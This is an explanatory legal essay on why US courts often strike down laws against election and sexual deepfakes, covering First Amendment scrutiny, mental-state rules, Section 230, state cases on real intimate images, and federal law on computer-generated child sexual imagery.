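# Why harms from synthetic media that almost everyone condemns are hard to prohibit by law

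## How American law decides whether speech may be banned

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that software has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Almost everyone in the United States condemns two kinds of deepfake: fake nude or sexual images of real people, and fabricated recordings of candidates meant to deceive voters. Fake sexual images belong to a wider class, nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes real photographs made or shared without the subject's consent.

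State legislatures have moved fast against both pornographic and political deepfakes. Ryan (2026), *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, a July 30 count for the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia, found 48 states with laws on pornographic deepfakes and 33 with laws on political ones. The laws on sexual images cover both children and adults in 36 states, and only one of those groups in the rest. Of all state deepfake laws, 87% date from 2024 or later. The votes have rarely been close. The *Tracker* maintained by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors such laws, records bipartisan support in every state that has passed an election deepfake law. Minnesota's legislature was nearly unanimous in banning nudification tools, software that makes a clothed person appear nude.

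Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect and judges had permanently blocked those of California and Hawaii. Few of the remaining laws have faced a full test in court, so the small number of defeats doesn't show that the rest would be upheld. Most of them are also milder than a ban. Axios lists only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as prohibiting political deepfakes outright (Minnesota and Texas only for a set period before an election), while the other states require a label. *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, adds Oregon to the list of bans.

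A judge may void a law that hardly any legislator opposed, mostly because judges and legislators decide different questions. Legislators vote on whether a harm is bad enough to forbid. A judge determines what else the statute's wording forbids and asks whether the state could have dealt with the harm while punishing less speech.

### The questions a court asks

The First Amendment forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech," and the Fourteenth Amendment extends this limit to the states. The limit applies to private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free-speech group FIRE, traces this rule to *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement that contained factual errors. Alabama argued that the First Amendment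 had no bearing on a suit between private parties. The Supreme Court disagreed because a court that orders someone to pay for speech is using state power. So a legislature cannot avoid the First Amendment by letting victims sue instead of making the speech a crime.

The First Amendment also covers videos made with AI. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that AI-generated content remains protected speech under current doctrine despite its harms. Mei is critical of this result and wants courts to rebuild the doctrine.

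To challenge a statute in court, a plaintiff must first establish standing by showing an actual or imminent injury. Someone already facing charges can do this easily. A speaker who wants to sue before posting must show a credible threat of enforcement. The Supreme Court found such a threat in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), where an anti-abortion group wanted to challenge Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. A satirist may lack standing if the satire is too obvious, because a statute limited to realistic fakes does not cover a video that nobody could take for real. Plaintiffs often ask right away for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continues. To get one, they must show, among other things, that they are likely to win.

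Once the plaintiff is properly in court, the judge asks whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on fake videos of candidates is content-based because it depends on the video's subject, while a limit on loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) explains that content-based laws can drive ideas or viewpoints out of public debate, so the Supreme Court treats them as "presumptively unconstitutional." Courts are similarly suspicious of compelled speech, a legal duty to say something, so a law requiring labels on videos can also be challenged in court.

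The state can escape that presumption if the speech falls in an unprotected category. Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) describes these as limited categories that the government may regulate because of their content, provided it does so evenhandedly. They include:

- obscenity, which is sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value;
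- child pornography;
- defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation;
- fraud;
- true threats of violence;
- incitement to imminent lawless action;
- speech that forms an integral part of a crime.

The list of unprotected categories of speech grows very slowly. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to add a category merely because the speech seemed to do more harm than good, and looked instead for a long tradition of punishing it. Deepfakes are too new to have such a tradition. Older law already covers a deepfake that is defamatory or obscene, but legislatures wrote the new statutes largely to catch what that law missed.

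If no category fits, the judge applies a level of scrutiny. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. States usually show the interest but tend to lose on the means, because a court can strike down the law if a single plausible alternative would burden less speech and work about as well. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts use mainly for content-neutral rules, is more lenient. It requires an important interest, served without burdening much more speech than necessary.

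Even intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient test, rules out some aims altogether. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Texas defended a law on social media moderation as a way to correct the mix of viewpoints on large platforms. The Supreme Court said such an interest fails that test because it amounts to suppressing some expression in favor of other expression. A state that defended a deepfake law as a way to improve political debate in general would meet the same objection. A much safer defense is that the law protects voters from a specific deception.

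Courts can also strike down a law for two drafting defects, overbreadth and vagueness. A law is overbroad if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. Unusually, a speaker whom the state could properly punish under a better statute can still challenge an overbroad one on behalf of others whose speech it threatens. A law is vague if people cannot tell what it forbids. A ban on "videos that distort the democratic process" would have both defects, because its meaning is unclear and on some readings it covers much campaign advertising.

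### Why a lie can be lawful

Under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a fabricated recording does not fall into an unprotected category of speech simply because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* recounts that the Stolen Valor Act made such lies a federal crime, punishable by up to a year in prison if they concerned the military's highest honors. The Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, holding that falsity alone does not put speech outside the First Amendment (Willamette Law Online, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012)).

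The six justices disagreed on why. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of them, applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that the government had a compelling interest in the integrity of military honors, but saw no evidence that lies like Alvarez's made the public think less of real medals. Milder remedies were also available, since other people could expose the liar, as they had exposed Alvarez, and the government could publish a searchable list of recipients. He worried more broadly that a government allowed to punish lies simply for being false could make a list of subjects on which lying is a crime.

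Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied something closer to intermediate scrutiny because easily checked false statements of fact deserve less protection than opinions or ideas. The Act still failed that test because it covered lies told at a family dinner or in a bar, where they hurt no one. Breyer thought a narrower statute might survive. But he was wary of punishing political lies, because although a lie in a campaign may well change votes, so may a prosecution, and officials could misuse the power to prosecute. Justice Alito, in dissent, would have upheld the Act. Because neither test won a majority, lower courts have had to choose between Kennedy's and Breyer's, and that choice can matter a great deal for a deepfake law.

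None of the justices doubted that the law may punish many lies. Fraud takes the victim's money, defamation damages a reputation, and perjury corrupts a court's judgment. Each requires proof of something more than falsity, usually a specific legal injury or a gain the liar sought. Congress followed this approach in the replacement statute of 2013, which, as Free Speech Center's *United States v. Alvarez* describes it, punishes fraudulent claims about military honors only when the speaker intends to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

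To ban a deepfake, a state therefore has to identify an injury beyond people believing something untrue. A sexual deepfake fairly clearly injures an identifiable person by violating their privacy and dignity. It is harder to say whom an election deepfake injures. The candidate may have a defamation claim. Voters are misled, but this happens in every campaign, mostly by lawful means.

### What the speaker must have known

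A statute also has to specify what the defendant must have known or intended. Lawyers call this the state of mind, or *mens rea*, and divide it into ranked levels. Each example in the table involves a person who shares a fabricated recording of a candidate.

| State of mind | What the state or plaintiff must prove | The person who shared the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing about the defendant's mind | is liable even after taking every care |
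| Negligence | A reasonable person would have noticed the problem | should have realized it was fake |
| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk | suspected it was fake and shared it anyway |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware of the fact | knew it was fake |
| Purpose | The defendant consciously wanted the result | shared it in order to deceive voters |

Each step up in the required state of mind protects more innocent speakers and gives prosecutors more to prove. It also matters what the speaker must have known or intended. Most people who make parodies, for example, know that their video is fake but don't want to fool anyone.

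*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) is the leading recent case on the minimum mental state the government must prove to punish speech. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who did not know him, and some of them frightened her badly. Colorado convicted him under an objective test that was in effect a negligence standard. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains that the state had to show that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, but did not have to prove that Counterman meant them that way. The Supreme Court sent the case back by a vote of seven to two.

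True threats are unprotected, but the speaker's state of mind still matters. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, Justice Kagan reasoned that if courts judge speech only by how reasonable observers would take it, people with something harmless to say may keep quiet because a misunderstanding could land them in jail. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Requiring a guilty state of mind reduces the risk to lawful speakers, but it also lets some guilty speakers go.

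The Court then set the size of this margin by requiring proof of recklessness. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the Court first looked at neighboring categories, especially defamation, where a public official who sues must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. The Court then judged that requiring proof of knowledge or purpose would make threats too hard to prosecute, "with diminishing returns for protected expression."

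*Counterman* concerns threats and does not set a minimum mental state for every speech law. A private citizen suing for defamation can often win by proving negligence, while incitement requires intent. Still, the decision gives challengers a good argument against the looser deepfake statutes. MultiState finds that some states require proof of intent to deceive, while others penalize distributors who knew "or should have known" that the content was fabricated. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which the Court found too low for threats of violence.

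### Striking down a whole law

A challenger can attack a law in two ways. In an as-applied challenge, the challenger argues that the state may not use the law against this speaker for this speech, and a win leaves the law in force for others. In a facial challenge, the challenger asks the court to void the law in general. Most of the well-known suits against deepfake laws include a facial challenge, and *Moody* shows how much a challenger must prove to win one.

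The case joined two 2021 laws, one from Florida and one from Texas, that limited how large platforms moderate their users' posts. Two appeals courts had reached opposite results. The Supreme Court threw out both judgments without finally deciding whether either law was valid, because both courts had looked mainly at the best-known services, such as Facebook's News Feed, and had not considered how the laws affected direct messaging or anything else they might cover. The Court said that judges must first determine everything a law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and compare them with those that do not. The challenger wins only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial in relation to the law's "plainly legitimate sweep." This is the overbreadth test again, and it is easier for challengers to meet than the rule outside the First Amendment, where they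 must usually show that a law has no valid applications.

*Far from a Punt, SCOTUS's NetChoice Decision Crushes Big Tech's Big Litigation*, by EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the ruling, stresses the Court's reason for its strictness about facial challenges. Such challenges often rest on speculation, and they block democratically enacted laws before anyone has seen the laws at work. A state defending a deepfake law can therefore point to the worst cases it covers, such as a foreign agent posting a fake concession speech on election morning, and argue that the law is plainly valid there. This defense is weaker when the statute targets political speech, because a large share of its applications may be doubtful. A court struck down California's main election deepfake law a year after *Moody*.

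### Section 230

A federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, also limits laws aimed at the websites that carry deepfakes. It provides that the law may not treat an online service, or anyone who uses one, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. If a user uploads a defamatory video, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site. A second clause protects sites that remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. A third blocks inconsistent state and local laws. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, a federal judge relied on that clause in 2025 to stop California from enforcing an election deepfake law against X and Rumble.

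Section 230's protection does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and Congress can amend it, though states cannot. It also covers only content that comes from another "information content provider," a term that includes anyone responsible even in part for creating the content. A site that merely hosts a fake image is therefore well protected, but a company whose own AI model produced the image has a weaker claim to protection because it arguably helped create it.

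Platforms would still have First Amendment defenses if Section 230 were repealed. *Moody* treated choosing what to show in a main feed as protected editorial activity, and Mei expects most state mandates on content moderation to fail for that reason.

### One fake video from start to finish

Suppose a state makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to distribute a realistic synthetic video of a candidate within 90 days of an election without the candidate's consent. Three weeks before the vote, a man named Tate uses a free app to make a video of Ruiz, who is running for governor. The video shows Ruiz telling a room of donors that she will close the state's rural hospitals, which she never said. Tate posts it without a label, hoping people will believe it, and 200,000 people watch.

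Tate has standing to challenge the law as soon as a prosecutor files charges, and probably earlier if the state has threatened to file them. The law is content-based because it singles out videos of candidates. The video does not clearly fit any category of unprotected speech. It is not ordinary fraud, because Tate took nobody's money. Defamation is possible, but a court might doubt that falsely attributing an unpopular policy, such as closing hospitals, to a politician damages her reputation in the legal sense. After *Alvarez*, the prosecutor cannot defeat Tate's challenge just by showing that the video is a lie.

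That leaves strict scrutiny, or intermediate scrutiny if the judge follows Breyer. The state has a strong interest in honest elections. But Tate's lawyer will ask why the state did not first require a label, limit the crime to people who mean to deceive, or leave it to Ruiz to post a denial. The state can reply that three weeks is a short time and that denials seldom reach as many people as the original. That argument has some force, but it would be stronger if the video had appeared the night before the vote.

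The lawyer will also point out that the statute covers many other people. It criminalizes a comedian's convincing impression of Ruiz and a news report that replays Tate's video to debunk it. Because the statute has no state-of-mind requirement, a retired teacher who shares the video believing it is real commits the same offense as Tate. The lawyer can use these examples to bring a facial challenge, but under *Moody* must show that such cases are substantial in number relative to cases like Tate's.

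The legislature could fix much of this by requiring proof that the defendant knew the video was fake and meant to deceive voters, and by exempting parody and news. Tate might well lose a challenge to the revised law, at least as applied to him. But the prosecutor would have to prove what Tate knew and intended, and if he had posted anonymously from abroad, there might be nobody to prosecute. Section 230 would be an obstacle to holding the website liable instead.

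Now suppose that Tate had used the same app to make a realistic nude image of Ruiz. The state would have a far better case for its law than it does with the hospital video. The harm does not depend on anyone believing the image is real, so neither an "AI-generated" label nor a denial would undo it. The less restrictive alternatives that cause the state so much trouble with the video are therefore mostly useless here. The category problem remains, however. Mei considers several of the recognized exceptions, including obscenity, and finds none that comfortably covers such images, so the state would still have to defend its law under some level of scrutiny.

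## State laws against sharing real intimate images

States began to outlaw sharing real intimate images well before software could fake them convincingly. New Jersey passed the first statute in 2004, and by 2013 only Alaska and Texas had followed. Justice Massa (2022), in *State of Indiana v. Conner Katz*, counted 45 more by 2021 and found that none of these laws had ultimately been struck down as unconstitutional. By August 2025, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, every state and the District of Columbia had some protection of this kind. The popular name, "revenge porn," is misleading because the offender may want money or attention rather than revenge, and the image need not be pornographic.

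High courts in Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota, Texas and Indiana have explained why these laws are constitutional. A state defending a law on sexual deepfakes would start with their reasoning, but some of it depends on the image being real.

### Five prosecutions

In Vermont, a woman sent nude photographs of herself over Facebook Messenger to a man named Anthony Coon. According to the opinion in Justia's *Vermont v. VanBuren*, Rebekah VanBuren, who called herself Coon's girlfriend, found the photographs in his account, posted them publicly the next day and tagged the woman. In Illinois, nude photographs that a neighbor had texted to Bethany Austin's fiancé appeared on Austin's iPad because the couple shared an iCloud account. After they broke up, he told relatives that she was crazy and had stopped cooking and doing chores. Justice Neville (2019) writes in *The People of the State of Illinois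 v. Bethany Austin* that Austin responded with a letter giving her side and attached four of the photographs.

In *State of Minnesota vs. Michael Anthony Casillas* (Hudson, 2020), the defendant had used his former girlfriend's login details to find a video of her having sex with another man, sent it to 44 people and posted it online. He received a 23-month prison sentence. In Indiana, Conner Katz secretly filmed his girlfriend during oral sex and sent the video to an ex-girlfriend on Snapchat. In the Texas case, *Ex parte Jones*, the defendant was charged with disclosing an intimate image without consent and challenged the statute before trial.

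Lower courts ruled against each of the five laws at least once. The Vermont trial judge thought the state had not shown why civil penalties would be inadequate. The Illinois trial judge reasoned that a woman who texts a nude selfie to her boyfriend gives up any expectation of privacy in it. Judge Larkin (2019) of Minnesota's intermediate appeals court found the statute overbroad in *State of Minnesota vs. Michael Anthony Casillas*. A Texas appeals court had struck down that state's law in 2018, partly because the law applied regardless of the sharer's intent. The Indiana trial judge simply adopted the Minnesota and Texas rulings, which those states' high courts later reversed.

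### Why the laws survived

The states' most ambitious argument was that intimate images shared without consent are unprotected speech, either as obscenity or as part of a new category for invasions of privacy. The Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota courts rejected both versions, and Indiana's also declined to create a new category. The Vermont court explained that obscenity law protects viewers' sensibilities, whereas these statutes protect the person in the picture. Hudson gave the example of a man who, against his wife's wishes, shares a photograph of her breastfeeding, which might violate the statute but is plainly not obscene. The Vermont and Illinois courts thought private sexual images were a strong candidate for a new category but left that step to the Supreme Court. The Minnesota court held unanimously that the statute covers some protected speech and that the state may restrict it anyway,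 though the Associated Press (2020) reported the decision as a ruling that sharing such images is not protected speech.

The states therefore had to satisfy some level of scrutiny. Only the Illinois court applied intermediate scrutiny, for two independent reasons. It considered the law content-neutral because the same photograph is legal to share with consent and illegal without it. It also held that the photographs concerned a purely private matter, which receives less protection than public debate. Justice Garman, dissenting with Justice Theis, replied that nobody commits this crime by sharing an unflattering picture of a clothed person, so the law does depend on content. The Indiana court unanimously agreed with the dissent on this point when Indiana borrowed the Illinois argument to defend its own law. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, supports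 the Illinois approach and recommends that other courts also avoid strict scrutiny. The choice may matter less than it seems, since according to the Vermont court, strict scrutiny of speech this private "may not look significantly different" from intermediate scrutiny.

The courts readily found a compelling interest, and Katz conceded it. According to a 2016 survey they cited, someone had posted or threatened to post explicit images of 4% of American internet users, about 10.4 million people. In a survey of victims, more than half said the images had appeared with their full name and social network profile. The opinions describe depression, suicides, stalking and lost jobs. The Vermont and Illinois courts also compared the laws to bans on disclosing medical records or Social Security numbers, which hardly anyone regards as censorship.

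The harder question was whether less restrictive means were available, because the defendants could point to a plausible alternative: letting victims sue. Justice Skoglund, the lone dissenter in Vermont, proposed triple damages and attorney's fees instead of prison. She also doubted that the state should protect people from "their own folly." The majorities answered that large damage awards can deter speech as much as prosecution does. A lawsuit may also publicize the victim's name, many offenders have no money to pay damages, and a court order seldom removes every copy.

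Hudson added that anyone who wants to share a private sexual image can ask permission first. She could not imagine an emergency that would require sending one immediately. This gives intimate-image laws a large advantage over election laws, where requiring a politician's consent would suppress a great deal of valuable speech.

### Intent to harm

The courts disagreed about how guilty a sender's mind must be. The table gives the rule for the basic offense in each case.

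| Case | Scrutiny | What the defendant must have known about the lack of consent | Intent to harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VanBuren* (Vermont, 2018 and 2019) | Strict | Knew of it | Yes |
| *Austin* (Illinois, 2019) | Intermediate | Knew or should have known | No |
| *Casillas* (Minnesota, 2020) | Strict, without deciding that it applied | Knew or should have known | No |
| *Jones* (Texas, 2021) | Strict | Knew or consciously disregarded the risk | No |
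| *Katz* (Indiana, 2022) | Strict | Knew or should have known | No |

The Texas court upheld the state's statute by reading it narrowly, so that it would not cover a stranger who innocently forwards a picture. Texas had by then amended the law to require intent to harm. In Minnesota, intent to harass makes the crime a felony, and prosecutors charged Casillas with the felony. The Vermont court expressly declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a malicious motive.

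Neville thought motive irrelevant, because the victim suffers the same exposure whatever the sender wanted. Most state legislatures chose to make malice an element of the offense. In 2019 the Illinois court counted only four states, including Illinois, that had not. Garman's dissent illustrates the risk of leaving malice out with the example of someone who receives an unsolicited nude photograph after a date and shows it to a friend, saying "look what this person sent me." At oral argument, the state conceded that this would be a felony if the recipient knew or should have known that the photograph was meant to stay private.

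All five rulings came before *Counterman* required at least recklessness for threats. A future defendant in Illinois, Minnesota or Indiana, where negligence about consent is enough to convict, could therefore challenge the law again. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Austin* and *Casillas* and has not ruled on these statutes.

### What the statutes have in common

The Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota laws share five limits, which did most of the work in persuading judges that they were narrowly tailored:

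- The person shown must be identifiable, from the image or from information posted with it.
- The statute defines the kind of image, usually by listing body parts and sexual acts.
- The person did not consent to the sharing. Consent to taking the picture, or to sending it to one partner, is not enough.
- The person had a reasonable expectation that the image would stay private.
- Exceptions protect such things as reports of crimes, medical treatment, images made in public or commercial settings, and matters of public concern.

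The Vermont court upheld the state's statute but dismissed the charge against VanBuren because the state had not shown that the woman had a reasonable expectation of privacy. She and Coon were not in a relationship when she sent the photographs, and the state had no evidence that he had promised to keep them to himself. The court required prosecutors to prove this expectation in every case because, without it, the state's interest would be too weak to justify punishing speech.

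### From a real image to a fake one

The older statutes may not cover a man who uses software to make a realistic nude image from a colleague's public profile picture and sends it around the office. Illinois defined "image" to include any "other depiction or portrayal" of a human body, which sounds broad enough to include a synthetic one. When the trial judge worried about a grandchild who finds nude sketches of a dead grandmother in an attic, the state's high court answered that the law protects only the living, and did not dispute that a sketch is an image. But an Illinois prosecutor must also show that the defendant obtained the image in circumstances where a reasonable person would know it was to remain private, and the man in the office made his image himself rather than obtaining it from someone. Vermont's privacy requirement would be an even bigger obstacle, since it defeated a charge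 over real photographs sent in a private message.

State legislatures can amend the wording of their intimate-image laws, and most have now passed separate deepfake laws. But in August 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General noted that many states still lacked protection against AI-made images. The association also said it was unsettled whether the federal right to sue over intimate images, which Congress created in 2022, covers fabricated ones.

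The constitutional problem is harder to fix. A fake discloses no private fact, because it shows nothing true about the victim's body or sex life. The comparison with medical records also fails, because a forged record reveals no diagnosis. Illinois's argument for content neutrality is weaker for fakes too, because it rested partly on how the sender got the picture.

Much of the rest carries over. A nude image of an office worker adds nothing to public debate whether it is real or not, although that argument is weaker for a politician or a celebrity. An employer who finds a convincing fake in a search may believe it. Strangers may harass the victim just as they would over a real picture, and a lawsuit is no better at removing the copies. A court could well find a compelling interest in all this, but it would have to describe the wrong as something other than disclosure. (Altered photographs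 of real children raise a related question under child pornography law.)

### What wrong does a fake do?

The four main candidates are falsity, appropriation of likeness, sexual autonomy, and dignity. It helps to ask what would remain of each if the image were clearly labeled "fake."

Falsity is the justification most familiar to courts. A realistic fake tells viewers that the victim posed nude or took part in a sex act, which can damage a reputation much as defamation does. *Alvarez* is not a serious obstacle, because the lie injures a particular person. The objection is that this justification leaves out much of what victims complain of, since a fake can humiliate them without fooling anyone. Labeling the image as fake therefore removes most of the legal wrong but leaves much of the injury. If a statute covers only images a reasonable person would take for real, as the federal definition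 of a digital forgery does, defendants can dispute whether it applies to labeled fakes. The state can reply that anyone who copies an image can crop the label out.

Appropriation of likeness means using someone's face without permission. In their 1890 article on the right to privacy, which the Vermont court quotes at length, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis extended an argument about unauthorized photographs to something close to a deepfake. If the law forbids reproducing a woman's face without her consent, they wrote, it should tolerate even less a depiction "colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination." Labeling the image as fake makes little difference under this theory, because the maker has still used her face. But likeness law mostly deals with commercial uses such as advertisements, and many people who make sexual fakes sell nothing. If every unapproved use of a face were unlawful,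 cartoonists and biographers would need permission too. The theory also doesn't explain why a fake nude is so much worse than a fake product endorsement.

Sexual autonomy explains that difference better. On this view, people are entitled to decide whether and to whom they appear sexually, and a fake takes that decision from them even if it is labeled as fake. Much of this idea already appears in the cases on real images. Neville called the lack of consent the core of the Illinois statute and quoted the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks, who sees the wrong as exposing a person's body "against her will." But a fake exposes somebody else's body, or nobody's. Without some limit, the principle would also cover a written sexual fantasy about a real person, or a crude drawing. Legislatures can limit it to realistic images that the maker shares with others, though they would need to explain why realism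 matters if deception does not.

The broadest justification a state could offer is dignity, since a fake degrades its subject. This fits the Vermont court's observation that people usually share intimate images to shame the victim rather than to arouse the viewer. Labeling the image as fake may do little to reduce the humiliation. But the First Amendment protects much degrading speech, including some that is sexual and invented. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the magazine had printed a mock advertisement, with a small notice calling it a parody, in which the minister Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother. The Supreme Court threw out his award for emotional distress, in part because no reasonable reader would have taken the text as fact. A private citizen shown in a lifelike image has a better claim than Falwell, a public figure mocked in print, but a state that relied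 on dignity alone would still have to distinguish his case.

Sexual autonomy seems the best replacement for privacy as the legal basis for banning synthetic intimate images, at least when the images are realistic and depict private citizens. Like the five rulings, it treats consent as central, and it still applies when an image is labeled as fake. A ban based on falsity would be easier to defend in court but would protect fewer victims.

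X.AI, the company behind the Grok image generator, sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) cites *Casillas* for the claim that nonconsensual sexual images generated by AI are "constitutionally unprotected." *Casillas* does not support this claim, because the court refused to create such a category even for real images and upheld the statute only after strict scrutiny. The brief also reports that X.AI concedes a compelling interest in blocking AI-generated sexual imagery, as Katz did for real images. The state would then have to show that its law is narrowly tailored. *Casillas* helps with that less than it appears to, because one of the limits that satisfied the court was the subject's reasonable expectation of privacy in the image.

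## Computer-generated sexual images of children

The high courts that upheld the laws on real intimate images first accepted that those images are protected speech. Child pornography is easier to ban because the Supreme Court declared it unprotected in 1982. But the Court reasoned that producing it requires abusing a real child, and in 2002 it struck down a federal ban on images made without a real child. That limit remains the law, though hardly anyone defends such images. Many judges and prosecutors now call child pornography "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM), although some federal statutes keep the older term.

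### Why child pornography is unprotected

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld New York's ban on distributing sexual performances by children under 16. New York's highest court had ruled against the ban because it also covered material that was not obscene, possibly including medical books. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York v. Ferber*, Justice White thought sexual depictions of children were too closely tied to abuse to deserve protection. A film permanently records what happened to the child, its circulation adds to the harm, and sales give producers a motive for further abuse. These harms do not depend on whether the material offends viewers, so the state does not have to prove obscenity.

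Banning possession at home raised a separate problem. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for keeping obscene material at home. Georgia had argued that it could protect people's minds from obscenity, but the Court thought this was not a legitimate purpose for the state. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend this right to child pornography because Ohio was trying to destroy a market that harmed children and could reasonably pursue buyers as well as sellers.

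### The 1996 ban on virtual images

Until 1996, federal law covered only depictions of actual children. Advances in computer technology led Congress to worry about images that involved no child but still endangered children, according to the Justice Department's brief defending the new ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. *Senate Report 104-358* sets out Congress's view that a molester can use a computer-made picture as effectively as a photograph. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 therefore banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

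A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the Act, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban on virtual images in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Kennedy, writing for five justices, found that the ban was not limited to either of the relevant categories of unprotected speech. It did not require proof of obscenity, so it could cover serious work, such as a film of *Romeo and Juliet* with adult actors playing the teenage lovers. *Ferber* did not support the ban either, because that decision was based on how the material was made, and no child was abused to make these images.

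The government offered four other justifications, and the Court rejected them all.

| The government's argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Abusers can use virtual images to groom children. | The state may punish grooming, but may not keep material from adults because children might see it. |
| The images encourage abusers to act. | A tendency to encourage crime is not enough, and the government had shown only a remote connection to abuse. |
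| Virtual images help sustain the market for real ones. | This is implausible, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a fake would do. |
| Prosecutors will struggle to prove that a picture shows a real child. | The state may not ban lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech that looks like it. |

Justice Thomas agreed with the result. The government had not identified any defendant who had escaped conviction by claiming that the images were computer-generated. But if technology ever made that defense work, Thomas wrote, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images. Justice O'Connor, who would have upheld the ban on virtual images, expected technology to reach that point soon.

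### Congress tries again

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One new offense relies on obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect whether or not a real child is involved. It covers an obscene depiction "of any kind," including a drawing or a cartoon, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the minor exists, but they do have to persuade a jury that the image is obscene. The Act also included a version of the offense that left out parts of the obscenity test, but a federal judge in Iowa held that version unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008).

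Appeals courts have upheld convictions for receiving obscene cartoons. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* describes the case of Dwight Whorley, a Virginia man who received 20 obscene anime cartoons on a computer. He argued that *Stanley* protected him because nobody can possess something without first receiving it. The Fourth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, rejected that argument in 2008, holding that *Stanley* covers possession at home and leaves the government free to regulate the channels of commerce. The Eighth Circuit later upheld Eddie Seaton's conviction for receiving obscene anime images. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction, which they said rested on a cartoon that depicted no real person.

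Another part of the Act rewrote the ban that the Court had struck down. The definition of child pornography now includes a computer image "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that no actual minor was used. This defense partly addresses the Court's objection, but Kennedy had warned in 2002 that making defendants prove their speech lawful would raise serious constitutional difficulties. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the revised definition.

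The Act also made it a crime, called pandering, to offer or request material presented as child pornography. Under the 1996 Act's version of this offense, one person's misleading advertisement could make material illegal for everyone who later possessed it. The 2003 offense depends on what the speaker believes, or wants someone else to believe. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *United States v. Williams* (2008), which involved a man who had offered pictures to an undercover agent in an internet chat room. Justice Scalia reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions. This holds even if the goods don't exist, much as someone can be guilty of attempting to sell drugs that turn out to be flour.

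Under *Williams*, a seller who passes off computer-generated images as real can be convicted of pandering, but one who openly describes them as computer-generated cannot, unless the images are obscene. Justice Souter, dissenting with Justice Ginsburg, objected that the government could use the pandering charge to punish dealings in images that *Free Speech Coalition* had protected. The majority answered that the crime is proposing the transaction and that the images themselves remain lawful.

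### Altered pictures of real children

Some fake images involve a real child because someone has altered an innocent photograph into a sexual one. Lawyers call these morphed images. The 1996 Act banned them in a separate clause that the plaintiffs in *Free Speech Coalition* did not challenge. Kennedy remarked that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to those in *Ferber*, but did not decide whether they are protected. The clause remains in force and covers images created or modified so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors don't have to prove the child's name if the face or another feature is recognizable.

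Most federal appeals courts to decide the question have held that the First Amendment does not protect morphed images. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the defendant had put the faces of real girls on the bodies of adult women. The Second Circuit ruled that using the girls' faces harmed them even though they had taken no part in any sexual act. The Sixth Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a civil suit against a lawyer who had altered stock photographs of two girls to make courtroom exhibits showing how hard it was to tell real images from virtual ones. The court upheld an award of $300,000 to the girls. The Fifth Circuit also ruled against protection in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), because the ruling in *Ferber* was based on the lasting damage to an identifiable child as well as on the original abuse.

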